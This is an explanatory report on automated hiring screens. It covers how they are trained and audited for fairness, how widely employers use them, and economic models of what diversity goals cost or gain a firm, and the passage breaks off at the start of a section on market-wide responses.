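# How algorithmic hiring screens affect employers' diversity incentives and who gets hired

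## How automated hiring screens work and how their fairness is measured

An automated hiring screen is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants before a person decides whom to hire. It can be as simple as a rule that rejects applications without a required licence or as elaborate as a spoken interview with an AI system. Employers adopted such software after online job boards made applying easier and applications multiplied, according to Liu, Eaton and colleagues in *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*. The applicants who pass the screen make up the shortlist. When there are thousands of applications, the hiring manager, who evaluates the shortlist and decides whom to hire, seldom looks beyond it.

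A screen can change the makeup of a workforce even when a person makes every final hiring decision. Many employers want to hire more people from groups underrepresented on their staff, or face legal pressure over whom they reject. Whether a screen helps or hinders them depends on what the software predicts and which measure of fairness they apply to the result.

### From application to offer

At a large company, a hiring manager typically defines the job, and a recruiter advertises it or approaches likely candidates. Applicants send résumés, which go into an applicant tracking system, a database that follows each candidate. A screen then scores or filters each application. If an application passes, a recruiter reads it and arranges interviews, and the hiring manager chooses who receives an offer. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide this sequence into job design,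 sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. They catalogued the functions of commercial recruiting products and found AI in the first four stages but not in offering.

The line between the software's work and the recruiter's is less clear in practice than in the diagram. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI in late 2025. Most insisted that they alone made the decisions. Yet one described moving the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved "almost blindly" to interview, and another saw no need to check the applicants the filter had removed. Others passed AI summaries of interviews straight to the hiring manager, who rarely opened the transcripts. A sample of 22 volunteers is not enough to establish how common these habits are, but their accounts suggest that people may sign off on decisions without weighing the alternatives.

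### The main kinds of screen

Keyword filters are the oldest kind and involve no learning. The employer lists requirements, and the software drops applications that fail them or ranks applications by how many they meet. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, distinguishes affirmative criteria, such as a particular skill, from negative ones, such as a criminal conviction. Among employers using such software to screen for middle-skill jobs, 48% filtered on employment gaps of more than six months. The filter has no information about the cause of a gap, so it treats one caused by a difficult pregnancy or a spouse's military posting like any other.

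Résumé models use supervised learning instead of the hand-written list. Engineers fit a model to past cases with known outcomes, then use it to predict the outcomes of new ones. The model takes in features of a résumé, such as degrees, skills and previous employers, and outputs a score. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) points out that the boundary between sourcing and screening is loose, since employers can use the same software to search a database for people to approach.

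Screens based on games or tests collect new data instead of relying on the résumé. The best-documented example is the vendor pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of its records. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. Twelve of the games are the same for every job, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for any further application within 330 days, so the same results can count at several employers.

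Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, process résumés as free text. A recruiter can paste in a résumé and a job description and ask for a percentage match, as one recruiter in *Resume-ing Control* did. The employer does not need to supply past hiring data, so this kind of screen is easy to set up, but it also means that nobody has fitted the score to the employer's own jobs.

In an AI interview, software asks the applicant questions by voice or video. Chicago Booth Review, a business-school magazine, describes voice interviews in which recruiters still make most final decisions, based on the transcripts. Some products also convert speech pace, tone or gestures into data, but Liu and colleagues caution that the accuracy of this function has not yet been validated.

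### What a screen learns to predict

Employers want a model to predict how well each applicant would do the job, but they rarely have a direct record of this. They can instead train it on past recruiters' choices, on who got hired, or on the later performance of those hired. This choice matters more than the sophistication of the software. A model that accurately predicts recruiters' choices will reproduce their mistakes as well as their good decisions.

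The standard example of bias in a hiring screen is a tool that Amazon built and then abandoned, as Reuters reported in October 2018. The tool rated résumés from one to five stars. Engineers had trained it on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club, or that came from graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon removed the effect of those terms but could not be sure that the model would not use other stand-ins for sex.

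Pymetrics used a different kind of target. For each job, according to Bommasani and colleagues, it took the game results of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The score therefore measures resemblance to the chosen employees. If the employer chooses its best performers, the score may be a reasonable proxy for ability, though the training data include no examples of people who took the job and failed at it. The employer influences the screen mainly by choosing these employees.

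Training a screen on job performance avoids copying recruiters directly, but an employer can observe job performance only for people who were hired, and interview performance only for people who were invited to interview. This is called the selective labels problem, where a label is the known outcome of a past case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states it in symbols. Let X be what the application records, let Y equal 1 if the person would do well, and let D equal 1 if a human selected that person. The employer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with record X would do well. The data give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among applicants with record X whom a human selected.

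The success rate among hired applicants can differ widely from the rate among all applicants. Suppose 100 past applicants had no degree. Recruiters hired 20 of them because their cover letters were unusually good, and 10 did well. A model trained on those hires, with data on degrees but not cover letters, would estimate a 50% success rate for applicants without degrees. If 16 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, the true rate is 26%. But nobody observed how those 80 would have performed, so the records are consistent with any rate from 10%, if all of them would have failed, to 90%, if all would have succeeded.

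*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out conditions that allow a single estimate instead of a range. Among applicants with the same recorded data, selection must have been unrelated to how they would have performed. Every type of applicant must also have had a real chance of selection. The cover letters in the example violate the first condition. A rule against hiring anyone without a degree would violate the second, because it leaves no outcomes for those applicants.

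Missing outcomes can sometimes help the group that recruiters disfavoured. If recruiters held one group to a higher standard, the people they hired from it would be unusually strong, and a model trained on performance could overrate the rest of that group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) argues that the more familiar pattern, in which the model reproduces the old prejudice, arises when its builders either train it to predict the human decision or record everyone the human rejected as a failure. In the example above, recording rejected applicants as failures would give applicants without a degree a success rate of 10%, the lowest the records allow.

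### How a score becomes a rejection

Applicants are screened out by score only once someone sets a cut-off. Pymetrics scores run from 0 to 1, and the standard practice is to recommend applicants above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications are not recommended. Some clients prefer three bands (red, yellow and green) or five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because positions receive an average of 2,404 applications. They cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools, in which employers shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of the ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

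Other employers rank the applicants and pass a fixed number. To make that shortlist more diverse, they have to remove one applicant for each one they add, whereas an employer using a cut-off can add people without removing anyone but has to do more interviews.

### Measuring fairness

Most measures of fairness start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

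impact ratio of group g = selection rate of g ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, possible discrimination is signaled when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. A substantially lower rate is called adverse impact, whether or not the employer intended it.

Three further criteria define a fair shortlist. Demographic parity requires every group to have the same selection rate. Equal selection requires the shortlist to hold equal numbers from each group, whatever the make-up of the applicant pool. Equalized odds takes account of ability by requiring that the same share of each group pass among applicants who could do the job, and likewise among those who could not.

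Suppose 100 people apply and the screen passes 50. Group A has 60 applicants, of whom 30 could do the job well. Group B has 40, of whom 10 could.

| Criterion that the shortlist meets | Passed from A (of 60) | Passed from B (of 40) | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 33 | 17 | 55% | 42.5% | 0.77 (B) |
| Demographic parity | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
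| Equal selection | 25 | 25 | 41.7% | 62.5% | 0.67 (A) |

In the equalized-odds row, the screen passes 80% of the capable applicants in each group (24 from A and 8 from B) and 30% of the others (9 from each). Equally capable applicants are treated alike, but the ratio of the groups' selection rates is still below four-fifths. The ratio is also below four-fifths under equal selection, but there A has the lower selection rate. If each group had 50 applicants, equal selection and demographic parity would be the same.

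Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Write q for the share of a group that could do the job, t for the pass rate of capable applicants and f for the pass rate of the rest. A group's selection rate is qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, as equalized odds demands, the gap between their selection rates is

(q of A − q of B) × (t − f) = (0.50 − 0.25) × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.125

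The gap disappears only if the groups are equally capable or if t equals f, in which case the screen does not distinguish capable applicants from others. A flawless screen would widen the gap. It would pass only the 40 capable applicants, producing selection rates of 50% and 25% and an impact ratio of 0.5.

All this assumes that the figures for q are accurate, which is what people dispute in practice. An employer can compute selection rates from counts of who applied and who passed. Checking equalized odds also requires knowing the ability of the people the screen rejected, which the employer can't observe because of selective labels. If the performance ratings are biased against B, a screen can meet equalized odds according to those ratings and still turn away capable people. Even the counts are often incomplete. Only 40.2% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had reported their race.

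Small samples complicate the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues count a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap in selection rates is statistically significant, with a z-statistic of at least 1.96. The z-statistic divides the gap by the variation that chance alone would typically produce. The equalized-odds row gives a z of about 1.2, so 100 applicants would not be enough to flag the screen. With 1,000 applicants in the same proportions, z would be about 3.9 and the same screen would fail. The result also depends on whether jobs are measured separately or together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out when all jobs are pooled, which is why US guidelines look at each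 job separately.

Personnel psychologists have long used a different test, which checks whether an assessment systematically over- or under-predicts for a particular group. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that the American Psychological Association's principles for selection procedures use this test and expressly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes.

An employer may care about the make-up of its shortlist for several reasons. A low impact ratio can bring a lawsuit or an investigation. Senior managers may have set a target, customers and recruits may judge the company by its staff, and some executives believe that a more varied workforce does better work. When Fuller and colleagues asked employers in early 2020 why they recruited from overlooked groups such as carers, veterans and people without degrees, 27% put innovative and diverse thinking among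 their top three reasons, 22% diversity targets set by leadership, 21% brand image and 18% compliance. In the 2023 survey by Liu and colleagues, 22% of organisations using AI hiring tools named diversity as their top priority in recruiting, compared with 32% for the quality of hires and 28% for equity and fairness. Both surveys recorded stated motives and did not measure how much predicted productivity an employer would give up for a more diverse shortlist.

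### How many employers use screens

Published estimates of the share of employers that screen applicants with algorithms range from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. Bommasani and colleagues state that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and Stanford HAI restates this as 90% using "AI screening tools". The number probably comes from Fuller and colleagues, who surveyed 2,275 executives in the US, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020, all at firms with at least 50 staff. They reported that 94% of employers used their recruitment management system to filter or rank middle-skill candidates, and 92% used it for high-skill ones. But only 63% of the firms had such a system (75% in the US), and the percentages appear to describe those firms alone. If so, about 59% of all the employers surveyed filtered or ranked middle-skill candidates by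 software, or roughly 70% in the US if the 94% holds there. These figures also include simple filters for a degree or a licence, which few people would call AI.

Figures are much lower in surveys that ask specifically about AI. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. The HR figure was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. Recruiting use includes scheduling interviews and writing job posts, so the share that screens applicants with AI must be smaller than 27%.

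Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, found that New Jersey employers made modest use of AI at every stage of hiring. They used it most in sourcing and least in collecting and assessing information about applicants, and more for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones. In the team's 2023 survey of 233 mostly midsize and large organisations, 38% had no AI hiring tool, and 46% of those with one never used it to score or rank applicants. Overall, about a third of the organisations used AI for scoring or ranking at least rarely, and about a quarter did so at least sometimes.

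The highest estimates of AI use in hiring come from companies that sell to recruiters or job-seekers. In *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, Bramwell (2026) reports that 79% of 1,000 US hiring managers surveyed by Resume Genius said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, mostly for administrative and early-stage tasks. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) puts AI use for résumé screening alone at 43% among more than 3,100 hiring managers worldwide. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of employers reported that AI rejects some applicants before any human review. Hiring managers who answer such polls may work disproportionately at large firms or be keen on the technology, and a broad question about AI "somewhere in hiring" also counts using a chatbot to draft a job advertisement.

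The evidence suggests that most firms with 50 or more staff use software to filter applicants, and that a minority of employers use AI to score them. An applicant's chance of facing an AI screen is probably higher than the share of employers that use one, because the largest organisations use AI most and receive the most applications.

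## What a diversity goal costs a single firm in theory

A firm that wants more hires from an under-represented group usually has to pass over some applicants with higher scores. In the simplest economic model, a modest goal costs the firm very little, but the cost rises quickly as the goal becomes more ambitious. This holds when the scores are the best available predictions of productivity. If the scores are noisier or more biased for one group than for another, a diversity goal can improve the firm's hires. The models below cover one firm with a fixed pool of applicants and leave out how workers and rival employers respond.

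### The firm's problem and its solution

Suppose a firm will hire exactly H people. It has a score s for each applicant, which is its best prediction of that person's productivity, and women are under-represented on its staff. The firm values each woman it hires at her predicted productivity plus an extra amount λ, the diversity weight. It picks its H hires to maximise

sum of the hires' scores + λ × number of women hired

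Hiring a man with score s adds s to this total, and hiring a woman with the same score adds s + λ. The firm therefore maximizes the total by adding λ to every woman's score, ranking all the applicants together and hiring the top H. Any other set of hires would leave out someone with a higher adjusted score than someone it includes, and swapping the two would raise the total. If the cut-off for men is c, the cut-off for women is c − λ.

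A firm that must hire a given number of women does best by hiring the highest-scoring women and the highest-scoring men, which produces a separate cut-off for each group. The gap between the cut-offs equals the weight that would have led the firm to hire the same people without the quota. It also equals the predicted productivity the firm loses in the last swap needed to meet the quota.

### Why the first steps are cheap

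In this example, 700 men and 300 women apply to a firm for 100 jobs. Men's and women's scores follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With no diversity weight, the firm hires the top tenth of each group, 70 men and 30 women, and their mean score is 1.755. The table shows what happens as the firm hires more women.

| Women hired | Men hired | Cut-off for men | Cut-off for women | Implied weight | Mean score of hires | Loss in mean score |
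|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.755 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.37 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 1.742 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.47 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.704 | 0.051 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.642 | 0.113 |

Hiring equal numbers of men and women lowers the average quality of hires by 0.051 standard deviations, or about 3% of what the firm gains by using the score instead of hiring at random. The first swap of a man for a woman lowers quality by almost nothing, because the best woman below the cut-off is nearly as good as the weakest man above it. By the time the firm reaches 50 women, each further swap replaces a man with a woman who is half a standard deviation weaker.

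Doubling the weight roughly doubles the number of swaps and also doubles the average cost of a swap, so the total cost roughly quadruples. If there are a men and b women per point of score near the original cut-off, then for small weights

number of swaps ≈ λ × ab / (a + b)

total score lost ≈ ½ × λ² × ab / (a + b)

In the example, a is about 123 and b is about 53. For a weight of 0.5, the formulas give 18 swaps and a total loss of 4.6 points across 100 hires, close to the exact figures of 20 swaps and 5.1 points.

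A firm's productivity-diversity frontier plots the highest mean score it can attain against the number of women it hires. The curve is flat at the top, where the firm ignores diversity, and gets steeper as the firm moves away from that point. A firm that doesn't pick the highest-scoring women or men is below the frontier and could increase diversity without lowering its mean score.

The pools in this example are identical, so a firm that hires equal numbers of men and women treats men less favourably. The men's impact ratio is just below 0.8 if the firm hires 35 women, and 0.43 if it hires 50.

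If women's scores average 0.5 lower than men's, with the same spread, a single cut-off selects about 86 men and 14 women, giving women an impact ratio of 0.39. To raise the ratio to 0.8, the firm hires 11 more women, which implies a weight of 0.37 and lowers the mean score by 0.022. Full demographic parity requires only another four or five women but lowers the mean by a further 0.020. Hiring equal numbers of men and women would lower it by 0.19 in total, nearly four times as much as when both groups' scores had the same distribution.

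Other fairness rules can still be expensive. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) study a decision-maker such as a bank that chooses whom to lend to. They prove that, in the worst case, the share of the best attainable profit lost to a fairness rule can approach 100% in a single round, even when the two groups' scores are distributed almost identically. Their rule is much more demanding than a quota. It requires the average scores of the two whole populations to be close after the loans have succeeded or failed, so the bank may have to lend at a loss to move an average. The best policy under that rule still has the form derived above, with a separate cut-off for each group.

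### From scores to productivity

A loss in score matters to the firm only to the extent that the score predicts performance. Let r be the correlation between score and later job performance, and assume it is the same for both groups. A hire who scores one standard deviation higher is then expected to perform r standard deviations better, so multiplying each loss above by r gives the expected loss in performance.

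For a single test, r is often around 0.3. Hiring 50 men and 50 women from identical pools would then lower average performance by 0.015 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of performance were worth $20,000 a year, the loss would be about $300 per hire per year, or about $500 with a better screen (r = 0.5).

A more accurate screen therefore increases the performance an employer gives up to reach a given level of diversity. Suppose an employer would give up 0.15 standard deviations of performance to hire a woman instead of a man. If r is 0.3, it will accept a score half a point lower from a woman, and the employer in the first example hires 50 women. If r is 0.6, it will accept a score only a quarter of a point lower, and the same employer hires about 40. A firm can become less diverse after buying better software even if everyone there cares about diversity as much as before. If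 the score predicts nothing, hiring more women doesn't lower expected performance.

In practice, selective labels keep the firm from knowing r with any precision.

### How a legal threshold differs from a weight

A firm that places some weight on diversity always adjusts its hiring a little, whereas a firm that cares only about the penalty for violating the four-fifths rule either changes nothing or adjusts just enough to comply.

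In the example where women score 0.5 lower, reaching a ratio of 0.8 lowers the combined score of the 100 hires by 2.2 points. At r = 0.3 and $20,000 per standard deviation, that costs the firm about $13,000 a year. The firm will raise its ratio from 0.39 to 0.8 only if the expected penalty, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is larger than this cost. It will stop at 0.8 because going further would cost more without reducing the expected penalty. The cost rises roughly with the square of the distance to 0.8, so a small expected penalty is enough to make firms just below 0.8 comply, while firms far below it may not comply at all. Firms already above 0.8 have no reason to change.

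The number of women needed also depends on the exact legal test. If a gap must also be statistically significant to fail the test, as in Bommasani and colleagues' version, the firm could stop at 22 women, with a ratio of 0.66, because a gap of that size among 1,000 applicants could plausibly be due to chance.

### Changing the cut-off or changing the prediction

In the model above, the diversity weight changes the women's cut-off but not the scores. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the general argument that a preference for fairness should change how an employer or college uses a prediction, for instance through different thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction itself. It therefore argues against the common instinct to make an algorithm fairer by hiding race or sex from it.

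However many women a firm decides to hire, it wants the most productive ones, and likewise for men, so it needs the most accurate ranking within each group. Making a prediction less precise so that it looks fairer makes these rankings less accurate, and the firm then gets worse hires for any given number of women.

Hiding group membership from a model can do this kind of damage. Suppose a gap in employment predicts weak performance among men but predicts nothing among women, whose gaps more often come from caring for children. A model that cannot use sex averages the two patterns and gives lower scores to everyone with a gap, so it ranks some women with gaps below weaker women without them. A model that uses sex avoids this mistake and lets the firm hire more women, better women or both. Kleinberg and colleagues report an example from college admissions in which including race raised both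 equity and efficiency. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion for a social planner who builds the algorithm herself, finding that her preference for equity should not affect how she trains it.

The argument assumes that the model is trained to predict the right outcome. If past ratings understate some women's work more than others', changing the cut-off won't correct the model's ranking of women. The argument also assumes that the employer may use different cut-offs for different groups, but US law forbids employers to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race or sex.

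### Weighting tests to balance validity and diversity

Personnel psychologists have worked under that constraint for decades. A test's validity is its correlation with job performance. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman et al., 2023) describes the dilemma as a pattern in which the assessments with the highest validity, such as cognitive ability tests, also tend to have the highest adverse impact. An employer with one cut-off for everybody can still influence who passes by giving more weight to tests on which the groups score alike.

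De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, developed a method that finds the weights giving the highest expected performance for each level of adverse impact. Their example is an employer hiring 15% of a pool that is 75% white and 25% Black, using four assessments. On average, white applicants outscore Black applicants by 1 standard deviation on the cognitive test, 0.23 in a structured interview, 0.09 on conscientiousness and 0.33 on biodata, a questionnaire about past experience. The cognitive test and the interview each correlate 0.30 with task performance, biodata 0.28 and conscientiousness 0.18. Most of these figures came from summaries of earlier studies.

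| Impact ratio | Expected performance of hires | Weight: cognitive ability | Weight: structured interview | Weight: conscientiousness | Weight: biodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

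The top row shows the result when an employer weights the tests purely to predict performance. Moving to the second row lowers expected performance by 5% and raises minority hiring by 51%. This move is again along the flat part of the frontier, and the employer makes it mainly by cutting the weight on the cognitive test by two-thirds. Complying with the four-fifths rule lowers expected performance by 40%, because the employer has to drop two of the four assessments and rely mostly on the weakest of them.

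Separate cut-offs would reduce expected performance far less than reweighting. If the employer kept the weights in the top row and set a different cut-off for each group to reach an impact ratio of 0.80, expected performance would be about 0.775, based on De Corte and colleagues' figures, almost the same as with no diversity goal. Part of the reason is that the racial gap in job performance in their data is smaller than the test scores would predict. Researchers measure that gap among people who were hired, so it may understate the gap among applicants. But even if the tests predicted the gap correctly, separate cut-offs would lower expected performance by only about 0.02, compared with 0.31 for reweighting. The difference illustrates Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that reweighting changes the prediction itself, discarding information about every applicant to change the balance between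 two groups.

Many employers could improve both diversity and expected performance. At an impact ratio of 0.48, expected performance ranges from 0.52 with the worst set of weights to 0.74 with the best. *Validity and Adverse Impact Potential of Predictor Composite Formation* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2008) points out that weights chosen ad hoc usually fall short of the frontier. Employers also typically calculate adverse impact only after scoring candidates, though they could estimate it when designing the system, according to Sackett, De Corte and Lievens in *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off*.

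### When scores are noisier for one group

So far we have assumed that the score is the firm's best prediction. A raw test mark or a recruiter's rating may not be, because it can be more reliable for some groups than for others. The economist Edmund Phelps showed in 1972 that an employer who knows this will treat equal scores from two groups differently, even if the employer is unprejudiced and the groups are equally able on average.

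In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) model an employer that does not know its estimates of applicants' quality are less accurate for one group than for the other. True quality follows the same bell curve in both groups. The employer sees true quality plus random error, which is larger for group A than for group B but does not bias either group's scores up or down. When the employer hires fewer than half the applicants and ignores group membership, it hires too many people from A, because larger errors give A more very high scores, many of them due to luck.

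They prove that demographic parity then always raises the average quality of the people selected, compared with ranking everyone together. The four-fifths rule never lowers it, and achieves part of the gain whenever it forces a change. (The only exception is an employer who selects exactly half the applicants, for whom all three methods choose the same people.)

The size of the effect depends on how unequal the errors are. In one of Emelianov and colleagues' settings, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.2 for B, and A makes up 40% of applicants. An employer hiring the top-scoring 10% of applicants would take 23% of A and about 1% of B, and its hires would average 0.57 standard deviations above the mean applicant in true quality. Under demographic parity, they would average 1.25. Emelianov and colleagues report gains of up to 40%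 across their experiments, though such percentages depend on where the quality scale starts, and a fifteenfold difference in error is extreme.

It would be a mistake to read this as a general argument for diversity. An employer who knew the size of the errors would correct each score by pulling it towards the average:

expected quality = average + [V / (V + E)] × (score − average)

Here V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the error for the applicant's group. In the setting above, the fraction in brackets is 0.10 for A and 0.96 for B. An applicant from A who scores three points above average has an expected quality only 0.3 above average, so the employer would prefer someone from B who scores one point above average. This fully informed employer would hire about 17% of B and almost nobody from A, and the average quality of its hires would be 1.47. Demographic parity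 improves on the naive ranking because it moves hiring part of the way towards this outcome.

Who benefits depends on which group has the noisier scores. If it is the minority, perhaps because the employer has seen fewer minority applicants, a naive employer filling competitive jobs hires too many of them, and parity would reduce their number. A well-built prediction model works more like the informed employer because it discounts unreliable information. An employer using one may therefore hire too few minority applicants, in which case a diversity goal again has a cost. The firm may recover some of that cost by learning more about the group it has rarely hired.

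Real groups may also differ in measured ability. Emelianov and colleagues took the marks of 384,977 candidates in an Indian engineering entrance exam, treated them as true quality and added artificial noise. Men's marks averaged 30.8 and women's 21.2. When women's marks were much noisier than men's and few places were available, parity raised the average quality of those selected by up to about 30%. Parity lowered average quality by about 2% when the noise was similar for both sexes.

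All these effects weaken if a later interview reveals each shortlisted applicant's true quality before the firm hires. Parity on the shortlist then still helps when the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of jobs. In an example where the firm hires 10% of applicants, parity helped when the shortlist included up to about 20% of applicants. Between 20% and 50%, it did slight harm, never more than 2%. Parity on the shortlist also did not guarantee parity among the hires, and with longer shortlists it sometimes left a wider gap than ignoring group membership did.

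### When evaluators are biased

If the people or software assigning scores underrate one group, a diversity weight can correct the error. In the earlier example, women score 0.5 lower on average. If they are in fact as good as men and evaluators have taken half a point off each woman's score, raising the impact ratio from 0.39 to 0.8 increases the hires' mean true quality from 1.719 to 1.752, even though it lowers their mean recorded score by 0.022. The recorded scores are the same whether or not the gap is real, so the firm cannot tell from them whether the diversity weight raises or lowers the quality of its hires.

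Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, analyse a cruder remedy, the Rooney Rule, and ask when such a rule improves the shortlist. The rule began in American professional football, where from 2002 teams had to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. Many companies have since adopted versions of it.

The model has n majority applicants and αn minority applicants, from whom a committee picks k finalists. Everyone's potential comes from the same power-law distribution, under which a few people are far better than the rest. The chance that a person's potential exceeds t is t raised to the power −(1 + δ), so a larger δ makes such people rarer. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides every minority applicant's potential by a bias factor β. The rule has an effect only when the committee would otherwise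 have chosen no minority finalist, in which case the best minority applicant replaces the weakest majority finalist.

The case of unlimited bias, in which the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority one, can be solved by hand. With two finalists, the rule replaces the second-best majority applicant. If the best majority applicant has an expected potential of z, then

second-best majority applicant = z × δ / (1 + δ)

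best minority applicant = z × α^(1/(1+δ))

The rule therefore improves the shortlist on average if α is greater than (δ / (1 + δ))^(1+δ). When δ = 1, α must exceed 0.25, which means more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. With 300 women and 700 men, α is 0.43. On average, the second-best man has 50% of the best man's potential and the best woman has 65%, so the rule raises the combined potential of the shortlist by about 10%. The best woman has more potential than the man she replaces only 51% of the time, and the average gain comes from the cases where she has much more.

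Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for limited bias, if the rule can help at all for a given α and δ, there is a threshold value of β above which it helps and below which it hurts. For the pool just described, their formula gives a threshold of about 3.5, so the rule would help only if the committee credited women with less than a third of their true potential. With milder bias, a woman who deserves the place will often make the shortlist without the rule, and a committee that chooses only men is more often right.

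This threshold applies only to two finalists and a field dominated by a few top performers. If the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more, provided the applicant pool is large. Potential may have an upper limit in jobs where one employee can only do so much. With such a limit, the rule helps under almost any bias if there are two finalists, the groups are the same size and the pool is large enough. Many applicants are then close to the maximum, so reserving a place barely lowers the finalists' potential. All these results assume that the groups are equally able.

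Other researchers have extended the model. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) covers people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, and *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) covers committees whose bias may fade as they see how good the minority candidates are.

A more diverse shortlist does not guarantee different hires, because a biased hiring manager can interview the required candidate and choose somebody else. In the NFL, which has such an interview requirement, three of the 32 teams had head coaches of colour in 2003, and the American Economic Association (2021) reported that the racial imbalance was unchanged 18 years later. Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, who model hiring in two stages in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, call the evidence on interview-stage rules inconclusive.

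### When interviews are costly

The models so far assume that gathering information takes no resources, but interviews take staff time. A firm that interviews candidates one after another must decide whom to interview next and when to stop. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) adds diversity goals to this problem.

Economists have known since the 1970s how a firm without a diversity goal should choose whom to interview and hire when interviews are costly. The firm gives each candidate an index, which is the quality a guaranteed alternative would need for the firm to be indifferent between hiring that alternative immediately and interviewing the candidate first. It interviews candidates from the highest index to the lowest and stops to hire one when that person's quality exceeds every remaining index. If two candidates have the same expected quality,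 the one whose quality is more uncertain gets the higher index, because the firm can reject a candidate after a bad interview.

Aminian and colleagues show that this method needs only a small change when the firm must hire equal numbers from two groups on average over many searches. The firm adds a constant to the value of every candidate from one group, subtracts the same constant for the other group, and sometimes randomises between two ways of breaking ties. The constant acts as the diversity weight, and the order of candidates within each group stays the same. If the goal applies to interviews instead of hires, the firm should behave as if interviews cost less for the under-represented group. This can change the order within a group, so the firm may interview people it would otherwise have ranked lower in their own group.

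They also simulated how much a diversity goal reduces the value of a firm's candidate search. Each simulated firm had 60 candidates, half from each group, and could hire up to 20. The two groups were equally good, but the firm's information understated the minority's quality by a factor that they varied. When the minority appeared to have 70% of its true quality, a firm without a diversity goal hired on average ten more people from the majority than from the minority. Requiring parity removed that gap and reduced the value of the search, as the firm measured it, by less than 6%. When value was measured by true quality, parity increased it at every level of bias they tried. That gain follows from assuming that the groups are equally good, as in the example of women marked down by half a point, and the simulation cannot show whether the assumption holds for any real employer.

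When bias is severe, parity hurts the firm considerably in the short run, and the firm may respond by hiring fewer people. Niazadeh told Chicago Booth that if one group looks very weak on paper, a firm forced to hire equal numbers might hire nobody, which "is not efficient, but it's very fair". Aminian and colleagues suggest a lower quota in such cases. A firm that has to fill a fixed number of jobs instead hires people with lower scores to meet a strict quota.

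## What happens when workers and other employers respond

A single firm can treat its applicants as given, but across a whole market, workers and other employers respond to how firms hire. Workers decide whether to train partly based on how employers treat people like them, and employers compete for the same applicants, often with similar software. In theory, these responses can make a diversity requirement unnecessary after a few years, or keep it necessary forever. They can also mean that a screen that helps each employer individually leaves employers worse off as a group.

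### How a gap between equally able groups sustains itself

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how two equally able groups can end up with different levels of skill. In its model, workers decide whether to pay for training that qualifies them for a good job. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they judge each worker by a test result and by the share of the worker's group they believe has trained. Workers anticipate the standard they will face and train only if training improves their chances of getting the job enough to cover the cost. The market is in equilibrium when the share of each group that trains matches what employers believed.

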